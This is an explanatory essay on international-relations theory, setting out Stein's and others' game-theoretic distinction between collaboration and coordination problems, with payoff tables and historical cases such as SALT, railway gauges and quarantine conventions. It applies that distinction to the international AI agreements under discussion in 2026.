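# Collaboration Problems and Coordination Problems in International AI Agreements

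## States, payoffs and international regimes

*Coordination and collaboration* (1982), by the political scientist Arthur Stein, argues that states make rules together to solve two kinds of problem. In a collaboration problem, each state is tempted to break the rule while the others keep it, so the states need ways to watch one another and penalize cheating. In a coordination problem, several rules would work, but the states have to settle on the same one, and after that none of them gains by leaving. Stein's sense of "coordination" is much narrower than that of diplomats, who use the word for almost any joint action. The difference between the two problems matters for the joint rules on artificial intelligence (AI) that governments are now discussing, because some agreements need inspectors and penalties, while others need little more than a text that everyone adopts.

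The theory starts from the fact that states have no government above them. If a company breaks a contract with another company in the same country, the other can sue, and officials will seize property if the loser does not pay. States have no enforcement this dependable. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those members include the United States and China, the leading AI powers. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a common government anarchy, whether or not there is disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that because states cannot hand final control over their conduct to anyone else, they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. The fear of a broken promise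 can then block a deal that would leave everyone better off. Yet governments do often bind themselves. History has arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces, and Oye asked why cooperation emerges in some cases and fails in others.

International regimes are part of the answer. A regime is a set of formal or informal rules by which states decide a matter jointly instead of each deciding alone. International mail is an everyday example. When someone in Nairobi sends a letter to Oslo with Kenyan stamps, the Norwegian postal service delivers it without charging the recipient, because both countries follow the rules that members of the Universal Postal Union have agreed on for carrying one another's mail and sharing the cost.

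Scholars have disagreed about what counts as a regime. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, sorted the existing definitions into three groups. The broadest counts any regular pattern of state behaviour as a regime, and the narrowest counts only explicit agreements that regulate what each state may do. Krasner's (1982) influential definition, in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, falls between them and covers principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge. Stein objected to the broadest definition because it would include arms races, in which each side responds to the other's last move but still decides alone. The objection matters for AI because the broadest definition would also count a race as a regime if the United States and China each sped up their own progress in response to the other's.

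### Reading a payoff table

Stein and Oye used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when states would want a regime. Their main tool is the payoff table, a grid showing how each state ranks the outcomes that its own choice and the other's can produce. In the simplest case, two states have two choices each, which makes four outcomes, and each state ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference, so a 4 does not mean twice as good as a 2, and comparing two states' numbers does not show which gains more. Oye noted that, in theory, the order is all that matters when states face a choice only once.

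Suppose two governments each decide whether to open their markets to foreign goods or close them with tariffs, and both agree with free-trade economists that a country gains by buying cheap goods from abroad even when other countries refuse to buy its own. (Oye, who used the same example, remarked that this view is more common in economics faculties than in trade ministries.) Each government then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as both markets open, only its own open, only the other's open, and both closed.

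| | State B opens its market | State B closes its market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A opens its market | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| State A closes its market | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's ranking and the second is B's. If B opens, A gets a 4 by opening and a 2 by closing. If B closes, A gets a 3 by opening and a 1 by closing. Opening is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for a state whatever the others do. B's position mirrors A's, so opening is B's dominant strategy too, and both governments open (the top left cell).

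That cell is an equilibrium, meaning that no state can gain by changing only its own choice. If A closed its market, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. The other three cells are not equilibria, because in each at least one government would do better by opening its market.

Both governments in the table rank two closed markets (1, 1) below two open ones (4, 4), so both would gain by moving together from the first to the second. Economists call an outcome Pareto-deficient when all parties prefer some other outcome to it. An outcome is an equilibrium, by contrast, when no state can do better by moving alone. In the trade table, the equilibrium is the outcome both governments like best. In some other tables, the equilibrium is Pareto-deficient, and no state can reach a better outcome by itself.

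These two governments need no regime, because each gets its favourite outcome by deciding alone. Stein put barter and disaster relief in the same class. The two governments could still sign a free-trade treaty and comply with it perfectly, but it would change nothing. This is why Oye advised scholars who see states cooperating to check first whether any of them had something to gain by cheating.

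Where a state can either keep a rule or break it, Oye reduced the check to two comparisons. The first is whether each state would rather have everyone keep the rule than have everyone break it. If some state would not, there is no bargain to make. The second is whether each state would rather be the only one to break the rule than the only one to keep it. If not, no state has a reason to cheat, as in the trade table, where being the only open market (3) is better than being the only closed one (2). On Oye's account, states' ability to bind themselves matters only where the answer to both comparisons is yes.

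Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, called the conflict-free situation harmony and thought it rare in world politics. He gave trade as an example of a case that looks harmonious but usually is not. The table above would describe trade if only its textbook benefits mattered. But cheap imports force some industries to shrink, those industries press their governments for protection, and governments that give in push part of the cost onto producers abroad. A government under this pressure may rank "our market closed, theirs open" first and "our market open, theirs closed" last. If both governments do so, each closes its market whatever the other does, and both like the result less than open trade. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard collaboration problem.

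The analysis depends almost entirely on how states rank the possible outcomes, and the analyst has to supply those rankings. They also change over time. Oye attributes such changes to, among other things, new military technology that favours attack, economic doctrine, and downturns that make governments keener on trade protection. Analysts have to infer from what officials say and do how Washington or Beijing ranks a world in which both slow down their AI work. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements comes from disagreement about these rankings.

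### The states and companies involved in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by adjusting a vast number of internal settings until the model performs well on enormous quantities of data. Training requires compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Frontier models need data centres full of specialised chips, and the expense keeps the number of serious competitors small.

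The United States and China are far ahead of other states in AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, reports that the United States outspends China on AI and that the two together outspend the rest of the world. Its figures for the two countries are not quite comparable, since the $110 billion for the United States is private investment and the $98 billion for China is a forecast of AI investment in 2025. Middle powers such as the United Kingdom look to AI for economic growth and worry about their access to the best models. Most developing countries have no frontier models of their own and depend on American or Chinese technology.

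These groups would fill in a payoff table differently. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by promising to limit frontier AI, while the United States or China could give up a great deal. The signatures so far fit that pattern. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

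Private companies build most frontier models. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that companies, more than states, increasingly control the most advanced computing power, the models and the direction of research. A government's promise about frontier AI is therefore largely a promise about what the companies on its territory will do, and its value depends on how well the government can monitor and direct them. Some companies also make their own commitments. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, joined the leaders of six countries in signing the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published. The United States did not sign, so three large American developers made a commitment that their own government had not made. Neither China nor any Chinese company signed.

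A payoff table simplifies by giving each state a single ranking of outcomes, as if the state were one person. Oye acknowledged that the approach takes nation-states as the primary actors. Haggard and Simmons complained that research on regimes had returned to treating states as unified, rational actors, and they wanted scholars to study how domestic politics shapes cooperation. American AI policy gives their complaint some support. On 23 September 2026, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), US lawmakers presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks. Two days later the White House announced a dialogue with China on the technology's "risks and benefits". The bill's sponsors and the White House would probably assign different payoffs to the United States. Still, one government signs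 a treaty and answers for breaking it, so treating the state as a single player remains a fair first approximation.

The word "superintelligence" is ambiguous in documents from 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two presidents had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council announcing one for "AI incidents". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said after a meeting with Xi in November that they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. He may have meant AI in general.

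Governments are discussing five kinds of AI rule, some much further along than others. The Paris signatories promised common methods for testing frontier models. Both they and the leaders behind the September call want developers or governments to report serious incidents. The Paris text also includes controls on misuse, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons, and mentions the risk of loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its makers' wishes in a way they cannot stop. Limits on training are more remote. The September signatories went only as far as asking UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification (checking whether a party is doing what it agreed to do) and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. Lawmakers and campaigners, more than governments, are demanding a bar on superintelligence, although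 Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, says world leaders want to slow the race towards it. A rule needs enforcement if a state that had signed it would do better by secretly breaking it while the others kept it. A government might well test AI models for flaws that endanger its own power grid whatever other governments did, and such a rule would need no enforcement. A promise to stop training a model that a rival might go on to build seems much less likely to hold without it.

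## Stein's two dilemmas: common interests and common aversions

Stein argues that states will form a regime, and so stop deciding alone, only if every state involved expects a better result from deciding jointly. He made this argument in *Coordination and collaboration* and reprinted it with slight changes in his book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). In a case like the trade table, states have no reason to stop deciding alone. Nor will a regime arise if separate decisions give one state its favourite outcome and leave the other aggrieved, because the satisfied state will not bargain. Stein's example is voluntary export restraint, in which a country limits its own sales to a trading partner, usually to avoid something worse such as a tariff. The exporter dislikes the arrangement but would hurt itself by abandoning it. Stein found two situations in which every state would expect to do better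 by deciding jointly, and named them the dilemma of common interests and the dilemma of common aversions.

### Common interests and the need for policing

A dilemma of common interests arises when states that decide separately reach an equilibrium that all of them rank below some other outcome. An example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the two protectionist governments faced over trade. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the American research organisation RAND, ran an experiment with a game of this form in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both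 confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for possessing firearms.

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanya stays silent | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Tanya confesses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets a 3 by staying silent and a 4 by confessing. If he confesses, she gets a 1 by staying silent and a 2 by confessing. Confessing is her dominant strategy and, by the same reasoning, his, so both confess (the bottom right cell). Both would prefer joint silence, but neither can reach it alone. If they did reach it, each could still do better by confessing.

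The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument only requires each prisoner to know their own payoffs. Even if Tanya were certain that Cinque would keep quiet, she would gain by confessing. Better communication therefore does not solve the problem, though it might in an assurance game, where each side prefers mutual restraint and breaks the deal only out of mistrust.

Stein applied this reasoning to arms. Two rival states would both rather live in a disarmed world than an armed one, but each does better with weapons whatever the other does. Signing a treaty does not remove the temptation, because cheating on it is then each state's dominant strategy. Political theorists whom Stein cites argue that people within a country escape this trap by accepting a government that can coerce all of them. States instead have to build some of a government's functions into their agreement,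 which Stein calls collaboration. They must define what counts as cheating, and each must be confident that it can spot cheating immediately.

Collaboration can hurt outsiders. Firms that want to fix prices face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off if the firms fail to solve it. Stein put the International Coffee Agreement, which divided the world coffee market among its members, in the same class as arms treaties. Its members also needed elaborate arrangements for monitoring and enforcement.

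Dilemmas of common interests include more than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose state B would keep a limit if state A did, but A would break it whether or not B kept it. B expects this and breaks the limit too, and both end up worse off than if both had kept it. Only A needs restraining, while B needs proof that A has complied. Stein expected regimes of this kind to put different duties on different states.

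### The SALT agreements

His main example of collaboration is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), each side promised not to start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and not to convert light-missile launchers into heavy-missile launchers. Each would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with that checking or deliberately hide anything from it. Questions about compliance went to a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from the two countries met in private.

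The negotiators agreed not to increase the dimensions of missile silos "significantly", which they defined as by more than 10–15 percent, but they could not agree on what made a missile heavy. On the day of signing, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation had not accepted. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a missile large enough to worry the United States. The United States raised the matter in 1975 to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered to it, though a State Department report, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The two governments defined a heavy missile in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, known as SALT II, which never entered into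 force. Under that treaty, a missile was heavy if it weighed more at launch, or could carry more, than the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed when they signed.

Monitoring caused as much trouble as definitions. In early 1977 the United States noticed a large net over a launcher at a Soviet test range and complained that it could hide a forbidden increase in size. The Soviet Union denied that the rules applied but took the net down. Soviet officials complained in turn about the shelters of about 2,700 square feet that American crews used to keep the weather out of missile silos during modernisation, saying they could count as deliberate concealment. The United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, which did not satisfy the Soviet side, and stopped using them in May 1979.

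These quarrels fit Stein's account well, since a state that fears secret cheating has reason to worry about a tent. They are weaker evidence that both sides were eager to cheat. The State Department report lists ambiguities, missed deadlines and faulty notifications, but no case in which Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had secretly built forbidden missiles. Perhaps the monitoring deterred cheating, or perhaps the temptation was smaller than the prisoner's dilemma implies. Stein noted in 1990 that a later chapter of his book challenges the standard view of arms issues as prisoner's dilemmas.

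### Common aversions and the power of convention

In a dilemma of common aversions, states agree on at least one outcome they want to avoid, but there are several equilibria and no state has a dominant strategy. In the simplest case, two drivers approach each other, and neither cares whether both keep left or both keep right. The payoffs are 1 for passing safely and 0 for blocking each other or crashing.

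| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Driver A should keep left if B does and right if B does. The drivers like these two equilibria equally well, but they have to reach the same one. If each tossed a coin, they would choose different sides half the time. Any convention that both know about solves the problem, and neither driver would then gain by ignoring it.

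If the two cars instead meet at a crossing, one heading north and the other east, each driver would most like to go first and would next prefer to wait while the other goes. Both waiting is worse for each driver, and a collision is worst.

| | Driver B goes | Driver B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver A goes | 1, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Driver A waits | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |

When drivers A and B meet at an intersection, there are two equilibria, with one car going and the other waiting, but each driver prefers to be the one who goes. This is distributional conflict, meaning disagreement over which of several acceptable outcomes to adopt because each favours a different party. Stein described two kinds of rule that could settle it. One depends on who the drivers are, so that Cadillacs always go ahead of Volkswagens. He called this "coordination for the powerful", because the same party would probably win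 every time. The other depends on circumstances, so that the car on the right always goes first and each driver has the advantage about half the time. Drivers may argue bitterly over which rule to adopt, but either would hold once adopted, because breaking it would risk a crash.

A driver may also settle the matter alone by going first and counting on the other to stop, though the two collide if both try it. Stein called this tactic preemption and thought it worked well where others could be expected to respect the claim.

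Stein's example of such a rule among states is the common railway gauge (the distance between the rails) of western Europe. Ordinary trains cannot run through where the gauge changes, so neighbouring railways gain by using the same one. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert 2001) traces how the common gauge spread. The English engineer George Stephenson built early railways with a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches because mining lines in his home region already used nearly the same width. Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted his gauge in the 1830s, though most railway engineers now think a somewhat wider one would be better for most purposes.

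The Netherlands and the German state of Baden chose wider gauges and came to regret it. Dutch ports lost trade to Belgium, whose railways connected directly with Germany's, and the Netherlands converted its track after Prussia showed interest in a direct link. Baden tried to persuade its neighbours to adopt its gauge, failed, and converted in 1854–55. Neither government faced inspectors or penalties, because the disadvantages of incompatible track were enough to make them convert.

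Puffert also found little evidence that governments first chose the gauge to build a continental network. Some followed British practice as the best available, and others fitted their track to British locomotives. Stein defines a regime by joint decision, yet much of this standard grew out of separate decisions. Railway gauge is therefore good evidence that a standard can last without enforcement, but it does little to show that states need a regime to arrive at one.

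Leaving a standard can be harder than adopting it. Spain kept its wide gauge for so long that the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has deterred it from changing. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) studies how railways in the southern United States abandoned their five-foot gauge together, converting 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886. By moving at the same time, they kept their links with one another while joining the national network.

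### Secret cheating and open defiance

States break the two kinds of rule for different reasons and in different ways. A state that cheats on a collaboration agreement wants the others to keep complying, so it hides its cheating. If it stockpiled forbidden missiles and its rival found out, the rival could build more too, and the advantage would vanish. A state that breaks a coordination rule wants to push the others to a different equilibrium. It has to act openly, because it cannot pressure governments that don't notice the breach. It is also worse off while it waits for them to give way. Stein expected such a state to threaten first, and to carry out the threat only if the others refused.

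Baden's conduct resembled this, although it had never accepted the standard it was resisting. Anyone could measure its track and see that it differed, without an inspector. Its neighbours could have followed Baden, but they waited for it to give up. When a state defies a coordination rule, the others have to decide whether to renegotiate, and better monitoring will not help them.

### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

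Stein calls coordination regimes self-enforcing, a term the economist Lester Telser had used in a different sense. In Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), an agreement is self-enforcing if the parties keep it without any outsider to judge violations or impose penalties. A party stops keeping the agreement only if its immediate gain from stopping is larger than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing.

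The numbers in this example represent amounts, no longer just ranks. Suppose cheating would bring a state a one-time gain of 3 and end an agreement that is worth 1 to it every year. If the state values each year's benefit at nine-tenths of the previous year's, the benefits it would lose from next year onward add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in all, so it keeps the agreement. If it cares less about the future and values each year's benefit at only half of the previous year's, the lost benefits add up to 1, so it cheats.

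By this reasoning, even parties to a prisoner's dilemma may keep their word, and Telser presented his theory as a solution to that game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash had seen this possibility in the early 1950s, when he commented on Flood and Dresher's work. If the game repeats with no fixed end, it can be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again.

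Stein calls a rule self-enforcing only if breaking it immediately hurts the state that breaks it, whatever the others do in response. A driver who crosses into oncoming traffic, for example, is in danger whether or not anyone enforces the rule. A state that cheats on an arms treaty, by contrast, loses only if others notice and retaliate. Agreements that are self-enforcing in Stein's sense therefore need no monitoring, while agreements that are self-enforcing in Telser's sense may still need it.

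Stein also doubted that repetition would keep states honest. The game would have to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear, and he thought the stakes in world politics were usually high enough for fear of exploitation to win out. One episode in the SALT record suggests he was too pessimistic. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old missile launchers as it put new ones on submarines, and in early 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 of them. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing record, Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans raised it. They also agreed to an American demand to hold back further submarines from sea trials until they had finished the dismantling, and they complied even though no court could have made them. Presumably they valued the agreement's future more than a few months' advantage, and they must have known that American satellites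 could see the launchers.

### Cases that strain the definitions

In the tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture each graze as many animals as possible until the grass is gone. Stein classed this as a dilemma of common interests, although it resembles a common aversion because nobody wants the pasture ruined. He based this on how he thought each herder would rank the outcomes. Being the only user comes first, followed by joint restraint, then joint overgrazing, even if it ruins the pasture, and last, holding back while the others graze freely. These are the rankings of the prisoner's dilemma. Ruin is only the second-worst outcome because a herder would rather share in it than hold back alone, whether or not that would save the grass for the others.

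Stein asks what each party would do if the others continued the harmful behaviour, even when they all fear the same disaster. Fishing states may all sincerely want to keep a sea full of fish, but if each would still overfish when the others did, they need a collaboration agreement with monitoring, not just a convention.

Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, is a genuine borderline case. Its table is almost the same as the one for the crossing. The difference is that both drivers rank swerving together above swerving alone, whereas at the crossing both rank waiting together below waiting alone. Written as a table, chicken looks like this:

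| | Driver B drives on | Driver B swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver A drives on | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Driver A swerves | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The drivers could coordinate on one of the two equilibria by agreeing who will swerve. They could also agree that both will swerve, which gives each its second-best outcome. But if B swerves, A can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by driving on, so an agreement that both will swerve needs the assurances of a collaboration regime. Stein thought that either solution could work and gave no-fault insurance as an example of collaboration in such a case.

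The philosopher David Lewis would not have counted chicken as a coordination problem. As *Coordination and collaboration* explains in a note, Lewis required equilibria in which neither side could make itself or the other better off by changing its own choice. In chicken, when A drives on and B swerves, A could raise B's payoff from 2 to 3 by swerving too. At the crossing, a change by either driver would leave both worse off. Stein classed chicken as a dilemma of common aversions, but he also noted that collaboration can solve it, so this classification does not determine which institutions the parties need.

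Both dilemmas disappear if states care only about doing better than their rivals. If the numbers in the prisoners' table are amounts and each prisoner wants only to come out ahead of the other, joint confession is no worse than joint silence, because both leave the prisoners level. On the road, all four outcomes leave the drivers level, including a head-on crash, so neither has any reason to avoid one. Stein concluded that such rivals have no common interests or aversions on which to build a regime. Scholars still dispute how closely real states resemble them, but Stein pointed out that with more than two states, not every pair can be in pure conflict.

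### How technology and knowledge change the rankings

Like Oye, Stein thought that states' rankings of outcomes can change. He traced these rankings to deeper causes, including the distribution of power, domestic interests, technology and knowledge. His example of technology was weapons. If states could build only defensive weapons, no state could use them to exploit an unarmed neighbour, so arming would no longer be a dominant strategy. States would then not face a prisoner's dilemma or need an arms regime.

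Stein illustrates the role of knowledge with quarantine. In the mid-nineteenth century, governments disagreed about what caused epidemics, and their quarantine rules varied widely. Some used the rules against commercial rivals. Then researchers identified the microbes behind diseases such as cholera and showed that mosquitoes spread yellow fever and rat fleas spread plague. In Stein's account, these discoveries changed what states wanted and made new agreements on quarantine possible. He conceded that science does not always end such quarrels, citing the political dispute over Japan's response to California's spraying against a fruit fly in 1981.

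The history was slower and messier than his summary suggests. At the first international conference on quarantine, in Paris in 1851, Britain and Austria argued that quarantine was useless against cholera because the disease spread through the general atmosphere. *Adrien Proust*, an article about a French delegate to the later conferences, attributes Britain's resistance to concern for its trade. When the conference met in Rome in 1885, the German delegates included Robert Koch, who championed the view that cholera spread through drinking water. The British still denied that ships could carry the disease from India to Europe and blocked any discussion of its cause.

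States ratified their first sanitary convention, on cholera, at Venice in 1892, according to the online history *Early International Health Efforts*. By then the work of Koch and Louis Pasteur had become more widely accepted. *The past and present of pandemic management* describes how delegates saw bacterial tests, steam sterilisation and medical inspections as ways to rely less on quarantine and keep commerce moving. An Italian delegate wanted the conference to apply the new science with as little interference with trade as possible. The commercial interests that had hindered agreement in 1851 were still strong, but governments could now protect health with less disruption to trade, so a common rule became easier to accept.

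## Other game types and the institutions they call for

In Stein's tables, two states each choose once between two options. Most regimes have many members, who can comply to varying degrees and deal with one another for decades. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal worked out how the two problems change under these conditions. He thought scholars were treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and he offered the coordination game as a second model.

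### More options, more states, more time

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper on treaty design, summarises Snidal's finding that when states can choose from a range of options instead of just two, the prisoner's dilemma keeps its structure but the coordination game does not. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a state that may build any number of missiles from 0 to 100 still gains by building a few more than it promised.

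Suppose two countries each set a product safety limit on a scale from 0 to 30. Country A prefers 0 and country B prefers 30, but both lose if the limits differ, because manufacturers then have to make two versions of each product. Let each country's loss be the square of the distance between its limit and its preferred limit, plus the square of the gap between the two limits. If they decide separately, they end up at 10 and 20, where each has a loss of 200 and neither can reduce it by changing its own limit alone. If they agreed on 12 and 18, each would have a loss of only 180. But with B at 18, A could reduce its loss to 162 by moving to 9. B has the same incentive to move back towards 30, so each country would gain by breaking the agreement even though both want their limits to match.

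Adding states usually makes a prisoner's dilemma harder to solve, but it need not make a coordination problem harder, because the incentive to deviate there does not grow with the number of members. Larger states always have more influence in a coordination problem, presumably because small states gain so much by matching them, as the Dutch railways did by matching Prussia's. In a prisoner's dilemma, adding members helps the larger states only if they can exclude others from the agreement.

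States in a prisoner's dilemma can keep their promises more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, as Telser's theory implies. In a coordination problem, a long relationship helps states learn what to expect of one another, but it also raises the stakes of the first choice. A government that will live with a standard for fifty years has reason to bargain harder over it than one that can change it in five.

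Snidal concluded that the two problems lead to regimes that differ in organisation, stability and adaptability. The direction of these differences follows from the games. A regime that solves a prisoner's dilemma has to keep monitoring its members and can decay when they stop believing in the penalties. A coordination regime needs a place to bargain and can then run with few staff. Its standard is hard to replace even when members want a better one, which is why the railways of the American South changed their gauge together.

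Snidal also expected a dominant state to play a different role in each type of game. According to Koremenos, Krasner later argued that a powerful state can settle a coordination problem without any institution by deciding who may negotiate, dictating the rules or changing what other states stand to gain.

### Mistrust without temptation

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it trusts the other to do the same.

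| | State B restrains itself | State B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State A does not | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by not doing so. If B does not, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by not doing so. There are two equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint (the top left cell). The only obstacle to reaching it is doubt about what the other state will do.

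Stein did not think this game called for a regime of the usual kind, since neither state would cheat on the outcome that both like best. He thought the two states need reassurance at most, and gave extradition treaties as an example. A government may gladly hand over fugitives to a neighbour that does the same but refuse if the neighbour shelters criminals, so a treaty helps by letting each know what to expect.

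How much reassurance a state needs depends on what it would lose by trusting wrongly. If the numbers in the table are treated as amounts, and p is the probability A assigns to B restraining itself, A expects 4p + (1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from the alternative, so it should restrain itself if p is above one half. If holding back alone would leave A with −10 instead of 1, p must exceed 12/13, or about 92 percent. A signed agreement may be enough for two governments that extradite bank robbers to each other, but two governments that each fear losing a war may want inspectors, even if neither wishes to cheat. They would still need penalties less than states in a prisoner's dilemma would, because inspections that found no violations would give each the assurance it needs to restrain itself.

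### Martin's four types

Lisa Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, asked when states do well to work through multilateral rules and organisations. Her answer depended on whether the problem was one of collaboration, coordination, assurance or suasion. In a suasion problem, one state will cooperate whatever happens, and another can take advantage of that.

Anti-piracy patrols could have this form. Suppose a large trading state has so much cargo at sea that it will patrol a strait even if nobody helps. A small trading state would like safe passage without paying for ships.

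| | Small state patrols | Small state does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large state patrols | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Large state does not | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The large state's dominant strategy is to patrol, and the small state's is to stay home. The outcome is the top right cell, which the small state likes best and which leaves the large state dissatisfied. Stein said that no regime arises in such a case because the satisfied state will not bargain. The large state can still try to change the small state's payoffs, for example by paying for its ships or threatening its trade.

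Martin argued that multilateral institutions are a feasible and efficient answer to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. As Koremenos summarises her reasoning, many states can usefully negotiate over which standard to adopt, and they rarely need an institution afterwards because the standard enforces itself. In collaboration problems, the useful institutions concentrate on enforcement. In assurance games, shared norms help states learn about each other's intentions. In suasion games, small states can use a multilateral forum to justify their conduct, but this rarely affects what the large state does. Martin added that, within these limits, powerful states choose the institutions that serve their interests.

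### From game types to design features

The four types still put each issue in a single category. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) instead measures each problem separately, so one issue can score high on several at once.

An enforcement problem, in their terms, is the strength of a state's incentive to cheat. They measured it by how much a state must value the future before it will keep the agreement. In the earlier example, cheating brought 3 at once and the agreement was worth 1 a year. A state that values each year's benefit at a fraction d of the previous year's would lose future benefits worth d/(1 − d) by cheating, so it would keep the agreement only if d were at least three-quarters. If cheating brought 9, d would have to be at least nine-tenths, so the enforcement problem would be more severe.

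They call distributional conflict a distribution problem, and it too varies in severity. It is absent when two drivers only need to drive on the same side of the road, and most severe when one state's gain is another's loss. Canada and the United States have had a distribution problem over Pacific salmon, where they had to divide a total catch of known size.

Koremenos and colleagues proposed sixteen conjectures about how such problems shape institutions. Six of them concern enforcement and distribution.

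| Design feature | As the enforcement problem grows | As the distribution problem grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Narrower | Wider |
| Scope (range of issues) | Wider | Wider |
| Centralization (tasks for a single body) | More | No conjecture |
| Flexibility (room to adjust the rules) | No conjecture | More |

The two problems call for different membership sizes. Cheating is harder to control in a large group, and if one of three members cheats, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. But disagreement over shares eases as a group grows. A state that compares its gains only with one rival's will resent every difference, while twenty states can find many more trades. When an issue has both problems, Koremenos and colleagues suggest keeping the membership small and widening the scope, so that a state that does badly on one matter can gain on another.

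A wider scope also gives states something to retaliate with. The American government might give in to domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine if it did not expect Europe to answer with one on American beef. But linking issues complicates the bargaining, and a quarrel over one issue can disrupt cooperation on the others.

Centralized institutions can work without enforcement powers of their own. The World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot enforce its rulings on trade disputes, yet states typically obey them. Under the 1998 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, national courts enforce the rules and a central inspection system checks that governments police their own firms. Governments that made promises about frontier AI would need a similar arrangement for their own developers.

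States may commit to an agreement for many years to deter cheating, but they then bargain harder because they will live with the terms for longer. The argument for flexibility is that a series of shorter agreements can ease the bargaining and, under certain conditions, still leave enough future cooperation at stake to deter cheating.

According to Koremenos and colleagues, technical standards have no enforcement problem. Everyone benefits when more states join, so membership tends to be open.

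### How the predictions fared

Eight case studies, on subjects from aviation to the treatment of prisoners of war, tested the conjectures. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) counted nearly 70 percent of the findings as strongly positive and about 11 percent as strongly negative. The conjectures about distribution held in seven of nine tests. Those about enforcement failed in four of eight, and the prediction that a severe enforcement problem narrows membership failed in all three cases that addressed it. States rarely expel one another from agreements, so exclusion is a weak threat. Excluding a state can also defeat an agreement's purpose. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany does nothing for the Dutch.

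Centralization did better as an answer to cheating, but in the two clearest positive cases the central body was not an international organisation. In one, private firms used arbitration, and in the other, the United States played the central role in Europe's postwar payments system. Koremenos and colleagues also found that much of what scholars call an enforcement problem is really uncertainty. A state that cannot see what another is doing fears that the other is cheating. This is the assurance game again, and better information can solve it without penalties.

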